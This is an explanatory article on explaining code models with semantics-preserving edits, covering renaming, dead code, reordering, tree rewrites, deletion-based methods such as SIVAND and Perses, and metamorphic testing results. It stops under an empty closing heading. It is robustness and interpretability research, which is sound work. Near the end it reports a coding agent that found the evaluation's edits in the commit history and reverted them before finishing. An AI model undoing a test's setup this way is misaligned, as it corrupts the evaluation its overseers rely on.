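# Semantics-preserving program edits as a way to explain code models

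## How code models are explained, and why deleting code distorts the result

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input or produces it. Some are small classifiers that label a single function, and others are large language models that write and repair whole programs. Nobody can tell from the weights of such a network why it gave a particular answer, so researchers often explain the answer by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. With an English sentence, the usual change is to delete a word. Deletion works badly for source code because a program with a piece missing is usually no longer a valid program. The alternative is a semantics-preserving edit, such as renaming a variable, which changes a program's text but not its behaviour when run.

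### One function in three forms

Take a short Python function that counts the even numbers in a list:

```python
def count_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Given the list `[3, 4, 8]`, it returns 2.

Before Python can run this text, it divides it into tokens, the lexical units of the language. These include keywords such as `for`, operators such as `%`, numbers, punctuation, and identifiers, which are the names the programmer chose (`count_even`, `nums`, `total`, `n`). Leaving aside line breaks and indentation, `count_even` has 26 tokens. A parser then builds a syntax tree (AST) from them, with the tokens at the leaves and constructs such as loops above them. In simplified form:

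```
function count_even
├── parameter: nums
├── assignment: total = 0
├── for loop: n in nums
│   └── if statement
│       ├── condition: n % 2 == 0
│       └── update: total += 1
└── return: total
```

A language model works on subtokens rather than the 26 tokens or the tree. Its tokenizer cuts the code into these pieces, which were frequent in a large body of text, and their boundaries need not match the grammar's. The first line of `count_even` might become `def`, ` count`, `_even`, `(nums` and `):`, which splits the function's name in two and joins `nums` to a bracket. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives a real case in which one tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot doesn't change what the program does, but the pieces become `.` and ` factorial`. In the paper's example, that space was enough to turn a model's wrong translation of the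 program into a correct one.

### What code models do

In method naming, an early task, the model reads the body of a function with its name hidden and predicts the name. *code2vec* (2018) does this by breaking the syntax tree into paths from one leaf to another and combining them into a single vector. In an example from *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020), code2vec predicts the name `swap` with a probability of 95.47% for a three-line function that exchanges two variables. For the function above, the correct name would be `count_even`.

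The same function can be used for other tasks. In code summarisation, the model writes a sentence such as "returns how many numbers in the list are even". In completion, it is given the first five lines and continues with `return total`. In output prediction, it is given the whole function and an input, such as `[3, 4, 8]`, and must give the result, 2. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests output prediction on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines.

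Large language models now do all of this and also translate programs, fix bugs and work as agents on whole codebases. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, have risen from single digits to over 95%. Explanation has not kept pace, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still call scoring the parts of a large language model's input largely an open problem.

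### Saliency scores

A saliency score, or attribution score, is a number for how much one part of the input contributed to the model's output. The most direct one is the deletion effect. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *p* for the part in question:

D(*p*) = log P(*y* | *x*) − log P(*y* | *x* without *p*)

The first term is the log-probability the model gives to the output given the whole input, and the second is the log-probability it gives to the same output after the deletion. A large positive D means the output became much less likely without the deleted part. A value near zero means the deletion made little difference, and a negative value means the output became more likely.

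Negative values do occur. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored the words of film reviews with a scaled version of this difference, using the probability of the correct label. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive verdict, erasing "bonehead" improved the model's prediction. *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (2023) reports a similar result for Code2Seq, a method-naming model that also reads paths through the syntax tree. Deleting tokens from one method lowered the probability of the predicted name from 0.8631 to 0.7516, while deleting tokens from another raised it from 0.3243 to 0.4421. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.14 for the first deletion and −0.31 for the second.

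Three other kinds of score are common:

- Gradient methods measure how quickly the output changes when the numbers that encode a subtoken change slightly.
- The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change in the output when a part joins the others, taken over every order in which the parts could arrive.
- Attention weights, the numbers by which a transformer mixes information between positions in its input, can also serve as scores, though very different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

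The Shapley value improves on the deletion effect when parts work together. Suppose the output is 1 if two parts are both present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either part reduces the output to 0, so each part has a deletion effect of 1 (measured on the output itself, without logarithms), and the two effects add up to twice the output. The Shapley value gives each part one half. Computing it exactly requires the model's output on every subset of the parts. The 26 tokens of `count_even` have about 67 million subsets, and very few of them parse.

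These numbers differ from a confidence score, which is the probability a model gives to a token it predicts. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) colours generated code by that probability. The colours show where the model was unsure, but not which part of the input led it to predict each token.

### What deletion does to a program

Here is what happens to `count_even` when a researcher deletes a part and the rest goes to Python with the input `[3, 4, 8]`:

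| Deleted | What is left | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `if` | text that does not parse | syntax error |
| the colon after `== 0` | text that does not parse | syntax error |
| `total = 0` | a function that uses `total` before it has a value | runtime error |
| `return` | a function that counts and then discards the count | `None` |
| `== 0` | a working function that counts odd numbers | 1 |

Deleting any one of the function's 26 tokens breaks it. For 23 of them, the deletion causes a syntax error. The other three are the parameter `nums`, the word `return` and the `total` that follows it. Without `nums` the call fails, and without either of the others the function returns `None`.

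Suppose a model could execute programs perfectly, and a researcher deleted one token at a time to find out which tokens lead it to the answer 2. Deleting any of the 26 tokens makes 2 incorrect, so the model would change its answer every time, and the colon would score as high as the `%`. The scores would correctly measure the effect of deletion, but they would be almost useless for explaining why the function returns 2.

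A less literal model, by contrast, may well answer 2 even when the colon is missing, much as a human reader would. The colon then scores about zero, and the researcher cannot tell whether the model ignores colons or inferred the missing one.

The same confusion appears in measured scores. In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) shortened `onCreate`, a Java method from an Android app, step by step, keeping only cuts after which *code2vec* still predicted the right name. The probability stayed at 0.98 or above while they removed most of the Android-specific code. It then fell to 0.46, when the method was a string of clipped words and stray semicolons. The next nine steps removed only a semicolon and a few letters from already meaningless names, yet the probability rose to 0.86. By the formula above, those characters have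 a joint deletion effect of about −0.63, as if they had been strong evidence against the name `onCreate`, which is hard to believe. Rabin and colleagues suggest that the probability may have dropped because the method had become so irregular, which would make the drop a reaction to damage.

This difficulty is called the out-of-distribution problem, because the model has to respond to a kind of input that was not in its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace the most concrete complaint to Hooker and colleagues, who argue that when performance falls after a deletion, either the lost information or the unfamiliarity of the new input could be responsible. Hase and colleagues think this argument needs strengthening, because for one trained model the deletion certainly caused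 the change. Their own objection is that training does not determine how the model should treat such inputs. Its response therefore depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights, which people do not expect an explanation to reflect.

*WheaCha* (2021) raises the same doubt about code models' predictions on cut-down programs, but notes that most of these models accept input that does not compile. A model that needs a syntax tree cannot process text that does not parse, but a language model returns a probability for any text, so the researcher gets no warning that a program is broken. Researchers disagree about whether broken programs can still be useful in an explanation.

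### Why generated code makes it worse

The discussion so far covers models that output a single answer. A model that generates code produces one subtoken at a time, and each subtoken depends on both the input and the subtokens already generated. This makes the output harder to explain in two ways.

One problem with deleting code comes from how models are trained. Many older language models learned to fill in masked words, so gaps were part of their normal input. Models that generate text learn to predict the next subtoken of ordinary text, so gaps may be unfamiliar to them. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured the effect of deletion on one such model, Google's small Gemma-2b, using sentences from film reviews. It counted an input as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99%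 of the original sentences. For the off-the-shelf model, 20% to 81% of the shortened sentences were out of distribution, depending on which attribution method had picked the words to delete. For a version fine-tuned on the task, at most 2.3% were. The experiment did not include code, where the share could be higher because the grammar is stricter, or lower because training data probably contains many half-finished programs.

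The other difficulty is that each output token depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a model receives only the line `def count_even(nums):` and writes the rest of the function, including the condition `if n % 2 == 0`. To measure how much `_even` matters, a researcher deletes it, which happens to leave a valid line, `def count(nums):`. If the model then writes a new output, it may produce `return len(nums)`, which leaves no later tokens to compare with the original ones. If the researcher instead keeps the original output and recomputes its probability, the model predicts `0` after seeing `if n % 2 ==`, which makes `0` the obvious next token regardless of the first line. The name `_even` then looks unimportant for that token, although it may be the reason the whole condition is there.

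If a deletion breaks the prompt, the model may use its first few tokens to repair the defect, and everything it generates afterward depends on that repair. Esmaeili notes that small deviations at a single token can grow into syntax errors or bugs later in the output.

Even finding the token to explain is hard. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 270 failures of a small language model on EvalPlus, a code-generation test. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would correct the program. They found a pair that met their criteria in 19.6% of the failures; the criteria also required the model to have clearly preferred the wrong token. Their method passes the difference between the two tokens' scores back through the network, without deleting anything. Across all their tests, including some outside code, they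 found it informative for some failures but not others.

### Names, structure and the unit of explanation

A score for `count_even` is of interest because a model could get the summary "counts even numbers" from the function's name alone or from the loop and the condition `n % 2 == 0`. Both give the right summary here, but they give different summaries when a programmer picks a bad name. Deletion is a poor way to find out whether code models rely on names or on structure, because removing either the whole name or part of the condition usually breaks the program. An edit that changes either the name or the structure and leaves the program working is a fairer test.

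An explanation method also has to choose which units of code to score and how to combine the scores of the subtokens inside them. The model processes subtokens, but separate scores for `count` and `_even` are of little help to a programmer. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, prefer to score larger units, such as a function signature or a block of code, and point out that developers do not reason one token at a time. *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (2023) averages scores by type of token, for instance over all keywords. The syntax tree offers units of many sizes, from the single `2` up through the condition, the `if` statement and the loop to the complete function.

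## How programs are edited without changing what they do

The most common semantics-preserving edits rename identifiers, insert dead code, reorder statements or rewrite part of the syntax tree. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) collected 94 different edits from 28 papers, 25 of which renamed variables. Software engineers use the term metamorphic testing for evaluating models with such edits. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a systematic review, found that the great majority of studies use edits that preserve the program's behaviour rather than edits that change it and should therefore change the correct answer.

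To make such an edit, a tool parses the program, finds the places in the syntax tree where the edit applies, changes the tree there and converts it back to text. The hard part is deciding where the edit is safe. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, set a strict standard. On every possible input, the old and new versions must return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same visible effects on the outside world, and either both stop or both run forever. Speed and memory use may differ.

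### Renaming identifiers

Neutral renaming turns the running example into this:

```python
def count_even(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        if var2 % 2 == 0:
            var1 += 1
    return var1
```

A plain search-and-replace for `n` would break the program, because the letter also occurs in `nums` and `return`. A renaming tool instead works with scopes, the regions of a program in which a name refers to one particular variable. For each variable, the tool collects the definition and every reference to it, picks a new name, checks that the name is free, and replaces all the occurrences together. `total` occurs three times, and changing only one occurrence would break the function. Measuring the effect of a renaming therefore gives a score for the variable as a whole, which can't be used to tell which occurrence mattered.

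If the new name is already in use, renaming may cause name capture. For example, suppose a tool renames `n` to `total` without checking for this. The function still parses and runs, but the loop overwrites the counter, so the function returns 9 instead of 2 for `[3, 4, 8]`.

Two variables can share a name without changing what a program does. Cohen (2016) shows this in *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* with two C programs, each with a global variable `x` and a function whose parameter is `y`. If the function returns `y + x`, renaming `x` to `y` turns the sum into `y + y`. If it returns `y + 1`, the same renaming is safe, because the function never refers to the global variable. Cohen wrote a renaming operation that distinguishes these cases and gave a computer-checked proof that a renamed program keeps the same set of possible behaviours. The proof assumes that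 no outside library uses either name. *Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)* (2014) instead repairs captures after an edit. Its algorithm compares which definition each name refers to before and after the edit, and renames again wherever a name refers to the wrong one.

Renaming is riskier when other code can refer to the name. A caller may write `count_even(nums=[3, 4, 8])`, which fails once `nums` is renamed to `var0`. Programs can also look up their own names while they run, which is called reflection. For example, `locals()["total"]` looks up the variable `total` using a string, which a scope analysis will not connect with the variable.

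Mahmud and colleagues deal with these risks by renaming very little. Their tool does not rename functions, parameters, loop variables or variables assigned more than once, among other things, so it would rename nothing in `count_even`. A researcher who studies one function without its callers can rename more, but still has to keep library names. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which compares informative, neutral and misleading names, leaves external names unchanged for this reason.

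When an identifier is renamed across a whole project, every file that uses it must change too, including the tests. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) presents a tool that renames about 900 identifiers per task in Java projects. It skips classes that databases or frameworks look up by name, methods that override library methods, and public methods with no caller inside the project, since code outside the project may call them. A language model proposes several new names for each identifier, and the tool uses the first that causes no collision. The tool then applies the same name in the tests, and a language model updates the task description to match.

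*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) leaves the files on disk unchanged. It builds one reversible mapping between the real names of the project's paths, modules and symbols and their substitutes, and translates between the two while the model works.

### Inserting dead code

Dead code is code that never runs or whose result nothing uses. Here are both kinds:

```python
def count_even(nums):
    total = 0
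    if False:
        limit = 10
    label = "odd"
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The algorithm picks a position, often at random, and inserts a prepared statement with a name the program doesn't already use. If the statement runs, like the assignment to `label`, it must not fail or affect anything else.

Adding code that never runs can still change what a program does. Python treats a name as local to a function if the function assigns to it anywhere. In a function that calls `len(nums)`, adding the dead block `if False: len = 0` therefore makes the call fail, because `len` now refers to a local variable that has no value. Edits can also change the behavior of code that uses reflection, so Mahmud and colleagues skip functions that inspect their own local variables and classes whose framework inspects their members.

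Wrapping existing code in an error handler is a borderline case. In *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Rabin and Alipour (2020) put Java statements inside a block that catches exceptions, and noted that this changes how the program handles errors. The version by Mahmud and colleagues catches an exception and immediately raises it again, so the rest of the program still receives it.

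If a model's answer changes after code is inserted, the added code has distracted the model. Insertions don't show how much the existing lines matter to the answer. For example, a model could ignore an inserted `label = "odd"` whether it based its answer on the `% 2` or on the name `total`.

### Reordering independent statements

Two neighbouring statements A and B can change places if neither depends on the other and the swap keeps any visible effects in the same order. There is no data dependence between them if A writes no variable that B reads, B writes no variable that A reads, and they write no variable in common. A control dependence exists when one statement determines whether the other runs, as the condition `n % 2 == 0` does for `total += 1`. Two print statements cannot change places because the swap would reorder their output.

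No two statements in `count_even` can be swapped, because the first line and the loop both write to `total`, the last line reads it, and the loop contains only one statement. After the insertion described above, `label = "odd"` could move ahead of `total = 0`, but `label = "odd"` is not part of the original function.

Dependences can also be hard to see. The statements `a.append(1)` and `b.append(2)` look independent, but if `a` and `b` are the same list, swapping the statements changes the order of its elements. A tool that avoids swapping such pairs has fewer functions it can edit. Whole methods are easier to move, because their order in a Java class normally doesn't affect how the class behaves. Drăgoi's tool generates ten random orders and keeps the one that moves the methods farthest.

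### Rewriting the syntax tree

Tree-level rewrites replace one construct with another that does the same work. A `for` loop can become a `while` loop:

```python
def count_even(nums):
    total = 0
    items = iter(nums)
    while True:
        try:
            n = next(items)
        except StopIteration:
            break
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

This is clumsy, but a shorter version that counts an index up to `len(nums)` would work only for lists and similar sequences. The original function also accepts sets and generators, which can't be indexed. Mahmud and colleagues use the longer form, and leave a loop unchanged if the program has redefined `iter`, `next` or `StopIteration`.

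Other rewrites have their own conditions:

- **Switch to if.** A `switch` statement chooses among cases by the value of one expression. The chain of `if` statements that replaces it must evaluate that expression only once, in case it has side effects. It must also reproduce fall-through, where a case without a `break` runs on into the next one. `count_even` has no `switch`.
- **Swapped operands.** `n % 2 == 0` can become `0 == n % 2`, but `2 % n` would be a different calculation. Addition is safe to swap for numbers and unsafe for strings, so Mahmud and colleagues first infer the types and give up if the inference is inconclusive.
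- **Constant folding.** Compilers replace an expression made of constants with its value, for instance `1 + 1` with `2`. `count_even` has nothing to fold, though the reverse edit would work on its `2`. The value must be exactly what the program would have computed, so in Python `0.1 + 0.2` becomes 0.30000000000000004. The folding must also not remove an error such as a division by zero. *COSET* (2019), a benchmark for code models, divides semantics-preserving edits into compiler optimisations like these and refactorings, which make code easier to read and maintain.

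Evaluation order is a subtler condition. Cohen gives the C expression `printf("A") + printf("B")`, which may print AB or BA because C does not fix which side runs first. If a tool stores the two results in separate variables on successive lines, the program can only print AB. The edit removes one possible behaviour and adds none, so whether it preserves semantics depends on whether the definition allows behaviours to be removed.

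### How researchers check the edits

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so every general check is partial. In practice, edits meant to preserve behaviour often change it. Hort and colleagues applied 39 published edits to C and C++ functions, read up to 20 results of each, and found that 23 of the edits changed behaviour. One edit moved the declaration of a counter `i` into the first of two loops, which left the second loop using a variable that no longer existed there. Some failures occurred because the functions contained code the original tools were not written to handle, such as assembly.

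Parsing catches only violations of the grammar. The version of `count_even` that returns 9 parses perfectly well.

In languages such as C and Java, compiling catches more errors, including the undeclared `i`. But a function cut out of its project often won't compile even before the edit, and Python's compiler doesn't check that names are defined.

For renaming, a researcher can also compare the two syntax trees with all names blanked out. This shows that only names have changed, but the version that returns 9 passes this check too. A stricter comparison that also requires different old names to have different new names would reject that version, because `n` and `total` have both become `total`. Neither comparison detects a caller in another file that still uses the old parameter name, and neither works for edits that are meant to change the tree.

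Running tests is the most direct way to check that an edit preserves behavior. Suppose a faulty tool moves `total = 0` below the loop. The function still correctly returns 0 for `[3, 5]` and fails only when the list contains an even number, so a test with only odd numbers would miss the fault. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edits at every possible place in three Python projects and ran about 43,000 tests. No test outcomes changed. They describe this as evidence rather than proof, since tests cover only part of what a program can do.

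Some researchers only read a sample of the edited programs, as Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*. If they miss an edit that changes what a program does, a model that correctly changes its answer will be counted as unstable.

### How the effect is measured

The measure is a close relative of the deletion effect. Write *x* for the original input, *y* for the output, and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ for *k* random versions of the same kind of edit:

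E = log P(*y* | *x*) − average of log P(*y* | *x*ᵢ) over the *k* versions

A positive E means the edits made the output less likely. If the output contains an edited name, that name has to change in the output too. For example, a model that completed the original function with `return total` should complete the neutrally renamed one with `return var1`, so the second term must use `return var1`.

The other common measure is the rate of changed answers, the share of edited versions for which the model's answer differs from its answer for the original program. It can be calculated without the model's probabilities, but it does not capture shifts in probability too small to change the answer.

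Here is an example with invented numbers. A model sees the body of `count_even` with the function's name hidden, and gives the right name a probability of 0.80. A researcher then makes three random versions of each of two edits:

| Edit | Probability of the right name in each version | E | Changed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral renaming | 0.40, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 of 3 |
| Dead code | 0.78, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 of 3 |

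With natural logarithms, an E of 0.85 means renaming made the right name about 2.3 times less likely on average. The second version alone would have given 1.39 and the third 0.47, so using a single random version could have been misleading. The placeholders also influence the model, and averaging reduces the effect of any one odd choice.

Randomness in a model's output can also change its answer without any edit. Mahmud and colleagues ran each coding agent (a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands) 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 edited versions, then measured the drop in its success rate. For a fixed total number of runs, running each version once gives the most precise estimate of the success rate. With *B* runs in total and *K* runs on each version, there are *B*/*K* versions. If σ² is the variance of the success probability between versions,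 and ν is the average variance between runs on the same version, the variance of the estimated success rate is (*K*σ² + ν)/*B*, which is smallest when *K* is 1.

A rate of changed answers is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In the experiment by Hort and colleagues, the 16 edits that had passed inspection changed the answers of two vulnerability detectors in 49% of cases, about the rate expected if yes-or-no answers were chosen by coin toss. A majority vote over the edited versions gave the better detector an accuracy of about 51%, compared with 65% on the original code. Always choosing the more common class would give about 54%, since that class contains 54% of the functions in the dataset. The detectors may have been extremely fragile, or the edited text may have differed from their training data in some unintended way, such as its formatting.

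What a change in the answer can reveal depends on the edit:

| Edit | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming | whether the answer depends on what a variable is called | which occurrence of the name mattered |
| Dead code | whether additions distract the model | how important the existing lines are |
| Reordering | whether the answer depends on an order the program does not need | how the model uses an order the program does need |
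| Tree rewrite | whether the answer depends on the choice of construct | which of the changed tokens caused the effect |

### The early systematic studies

In *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019) tested *code2vec*, a model that predicts method names, on a Java method that checks whether a number is prime. The model correctly predicted the name `isPrime`. When they replaced the method's `for` loop with a `while` loop, the model predicted `skip`, and `isPrime` was not among its top five predictions. The example came from a small set they tried in an online demonstration.

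Rabin and Alipour then applied seven edits to about two million Java methods, counting a method again for each edit that suited it. The fullest version of this work is by Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*. They dropped the error-handling edit and kept six: variable renaming, swapping boolean values, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, turning `switch` into `if`, swapping independent statements, and inserting an unused string. They tested three method-naming models, code2vec, code2seq and GGNN, a graph network that adds data-flow links to the syntax tree. Each was trained on three collections of Java code, the largest with about 16 million methods. The edits produced 2.8 million new methods, each changed in one place. The table gives the percentage for which the predicted name changed, averaged over the three collections:

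| Edit | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variable renaming | 44.9 | 48.5 | 33.4 |
| Boolean swap | 49.2 | 49.0 | 32.5 |
| Loop exchange | 52.3 | 44.0 | 33.2 |
| Switch to if | 38.4 | 32.8 | 44.8 |
| Statement swap | 65.4 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| Unused string | 33.8 | 39.2 | 38.5 |

For individual collections, the figures range from 26% to 73%. In one case, renaming the parameter `other` to `var0` changed code2vec's prediction from the correct `compareTo` to `getCount`.

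The most surprising result is the 65% for swapping two statements, since this edit leaves every name and statement intact. Rabin and colleagues suggest that the reason is that code2vec learns a separate vector for each complete path between leaves of the tree, so a path that changes direction after the swap counts as a different path. code2seq encodes each path node by node in both directions, which may make it less sensitive to order.

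However, the headline rates overstate the damage, because many of the changes replaced one wrong name with another. On the original methods, wrong predictions outnumbered right ones by 2.8 to 1, and they were also far more likely to change after an edit. GGNN, for example, changed 2% to 9% of its right answers and 31% to 62% of its wrong ones, depending on the edit and the collection. On average, an edit made a right answer wrong in 23% of cases for code2vec, 20% for code2seq and under 5% for GGNN.

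The rows are also not strictly comparable, because each edit applies to a different set of methods. In the smallest collection, all 44,426 test methods could receive an unused string, but only 3,397 had two statements that could be swapped and 246 had a suitable `switch`. Predictions from code2vec and code2seq changed more often for longer methods, so method length may explain part of the difference between edits.

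All three models were small networks trained for a single task, and large language models have since replaced them. Newer studies mostly measure success at a task, so their results cannot be compared directly with the percentages above, but they suggest that the stronger language models are much more stable. Wen and colleagues had seven language models translate short programs into Python after five kinds of disguise, including neutral renaming and dead branches. GPT-4.1 went from 92.9% correct to 90.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B from 88.3% to 90.5%. The weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%.

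Results for coding agents are mixed. Mahmud and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent programs on two benchmarks. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points after the edits, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations. Drăgoi found no significant drop for Claude Code or Codex on 25 Java tasks, but random variation between runs was larger than any difference between the original and edited projects. Agents can also undo the edits. In one run that Mahmud and colleagues examined, an agent using MiniMax M2.5 looked through the project's history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and reversed it before making its final changes.

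## Whether an explanation may use broken programs

Editing a program without breaking it takes a lot of care, and researchers who only want to know what a model responds to may doubt that the care is worthwhile. Some researchers therefore delete code freely, while others allow only edits that a programmer could plausibly have written.

### The case for deletion

An explanation of a prediction is about the model, which is a function from text to output. If the model predicts `onCreate` for a fragment that no compiler would accept, that is as much a fact about the model as its prediction for the full method. Requiring working programs could even hide whether the model needs them, because a researcher who tests it only on complete functions cannot find out.

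Rabin and colleagues take this position openly. SIVAND, the tool with which they shortened `onCreate`, borrows delta debugging, a technique programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program to the few characters responsible. SIVAND keeps the model's prediction instead of the crash:

1. Split the program into two pieces of about equal length.
2. Give the model each piece alone. If one of them keeps the prediction, throw the rest away and start again with that piece.
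3. Otherwise, give the model the program without each piece in turn. If the prediction survives, drop that piece and go back to step 2 with what is left.
4. Otherwise, cut the program into twice as many pieces and go back to step 2. Stop when the pieces are single tokens and every deletion changes the prediction.

SIVAND first cuts `count_even` after 13 tokens, into `def count_even(nums): total = 0 for n in nums` and `: if n % 2 == 0: total += 1 return total`. Neither piece parses, but if a model still writes the summary "counts even numbers" for the first, that single run shows that the model doesn't need the condition to produce the summary.

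The final fragment is minimal only in the sense that deleting any single remaining token changes the prediction. A smaller fragment may still exist, because deleting two tokens together can keep a prediction that deleting either one alone would change.

Rabin and colleagues tried SIVAND on four models. Two of them, code2vec and code2seq, named Java methods. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, looked for misused variables in Python functions. On average, SIVAND removed 62% of the tokens it was allowed to remove for code2vec, 61% for code2seq, 94% for the recurrent network and 89% for the transformer. For the two bug finders, it had to keep every occurrence of a variable, since those are the possible answers. SIVAND shortened inputs about as much when the model's prediction was wrong as when it was right.

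The fragments also differed between models in a sensible way. One Python function had `mtime` where it should have had `name`. The recurrent network's fragment kept mainly the call that received the wrong variable. The transformer's kept a later line that assigned a value to `mtime`, which is suspicious because the function had already used that variable. Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models base their predictions on a few small patterns and hardly on the function as a whole.

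SIVAND finds a fragment of a program that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. The full program may contain several such fragments, and the one SIVAND finds may not be the one the model used.

### Deleting whole branches of the syntax tree

code2vec and code2seq need a syntax tree, so SIVAND has to discard every candidate that does not parse. For code2vec, an average search produced 351 candidates, of which only 37 parsed. About 34 of those kept the prediction, so almost all the candidates that failed did so because they did not parse.

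In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) replaced delta debugging with Perses, a program reducer that follows the grammar. Perses parses the program and walks through the tree. At each node that the grammar allows to be absent, it tries deleting the node and everything below it, and keeps the deletion if the model's prediction stays the same. It repeats this until no further deletion is possible. In `count_even`, Perses could not delete the `if` statement alone, because a Python loop needs a body, but it could delete the whole loop, leaving a working function that always returns 0.

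The comparison used 350 Java methods: 100 with common names, 100 with rare names, 100 short ones and 50 long ones. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that 100% of the candidates from Perses were syntactically valid, compared with about 10% of those from delta debugging. Perses also removed 20% more tokens on average, took 70% fewer steps and needed about half the time. For methods of around 100 lines, the time fell from 17 minutes to 8. These times exclude loading the model, which Perses has to do again at every step.

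Perses, the stricter method, deletes more than delta debugging. For these two models, both methods have to end with code that parses, and delta debugging, which cuts at arbitrary points, often gets stuck on the way. Perses is a better search for the same kind of explanation, and it does not try to preserve what the program does.

Rabin's example of a method that code2seq names `main` shows how much the result depends on the tool. The original sets a property and then calls `Main.main(args)`. Three kinds of deletion left three different fragments, all of which code2seq still names `main`:

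| Unit of deletion | What is left |
| --- | --- |
| Characters | `d f(Sg[]r) {y(C,""); Main(ar); }` |
| Tokens | `void f(String[]args) { (""); (args); }` |
| Branches of the syntax tree | `void f(String args) { }` |

The character version suggests that the model uses the call to `Main`, and the tree version that it uses the method's signature. Rabin treats them as complementary explanations, which is fair as long as nobody treats either one as complete. The tree version is grammatical Java, but its empty method takes a single string, and a usable `main` method needs an array of strings. The right answer has therefore arguably changed, even though the model still gives the same one.

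Rabin and colleagues ran a test that bears on whether researchers can learn about working programs from such fragments. They reduced methods with ten common names and listed the key tokens for each name, meaning those found in at least half of its reduced programs. When they used Perses to reduce programs for code2seq, the key tokens for `main` were `void`, `String` and `args`. They then renamed variables in the original methods to `var`, one at a time. Across all variables, this changed code2seq's prediction in 93 of 658 cases, or 14%. For variables on the key list, it did so in 80 of 211 cases, or 38%. If the 211 cases are part of the 658, as the description implies, the other 447 renamings changed only 13 predictions, or 3%.

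The best evidence for deletion is that fragments that no longer did anything useful still predicted fairly well which semantics-preserving edits would matter. The effect was weaker for *code2vec*, at 18% for key variables compared with 11% for all variables. Renaming variables inside the fragments changed up to 65% of predictions, but that is weaker evidence because a reduced program is by construction one small change away from a different prediction.

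### Training the model on gaps

Another way to defend deletion is to make gaps familiar to the model. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) does this for models of ordinary text. To explain one predicted word, its method starts with no context rather than the full input. It then repeatedly adds whichever earlier word makes the predicted word most likely, and stops when the predicted word is the model's first choice. The chosen words are called a greedy rationale.

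In an example from Vafa and colleagues, the word to explain is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". The probability of "bark" is 0.04 after adding "The", 0.13 after adding "hungry" and 0.41 after adding "loud", so the greedy method adds "loud" to the rationale. Finding the smallest possible set of words would take far too long on most inputs. On 40 short prompts where they did search exhaustively, greedy rationales averaged 1.2 times the minimum length, compared with 2.6 times for the best of six methods based on gradients or attention.

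The early steps depend on nearly empty inputs, which an ordinary language model is not trained on. GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "the" again when its only input is the word "the" in any position but the first. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on text with random words missing. This reduced the repetition and did not hurt performance on complete text.

Such training gives deletion a definite meaning. Write *S* for the tokens that remain and *m* for a possible filling of the gaps. The trained model's probability for the output *y* should approximate

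P(*y* | *S*) = Σ P(*y* | *S*, *m*) P(*m* | *S*), summed over all *m*

The model averages over everything that could fill the gap. If the colon after `== 0` is missing from `count_even`, almost nothing but a colon fits, so the sum has one large term. The colon scores near zero because the other tokens already make it predictable. If the `0` is missing, both `0` and `1` fit, so the output becomes a mixture of "counts even numbers" and "counts odd numbers", and the `0` gets a high score. The experiments used only ordinary text, although CodeQ, an explanation method for code models, builds on greedy rationales.

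An obvious objection is that the fine-tuned model is a different model, which may not rely on the same words as the original even if it performs equally well on complete text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give contradictory attributions for the same input. The objection does not apply if the fine-tuned model is the one people will use. Otherwise, a researcher could give both models the same edits that keep the program working and check whether their outputs change in the same way.

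### The case for plausible programs

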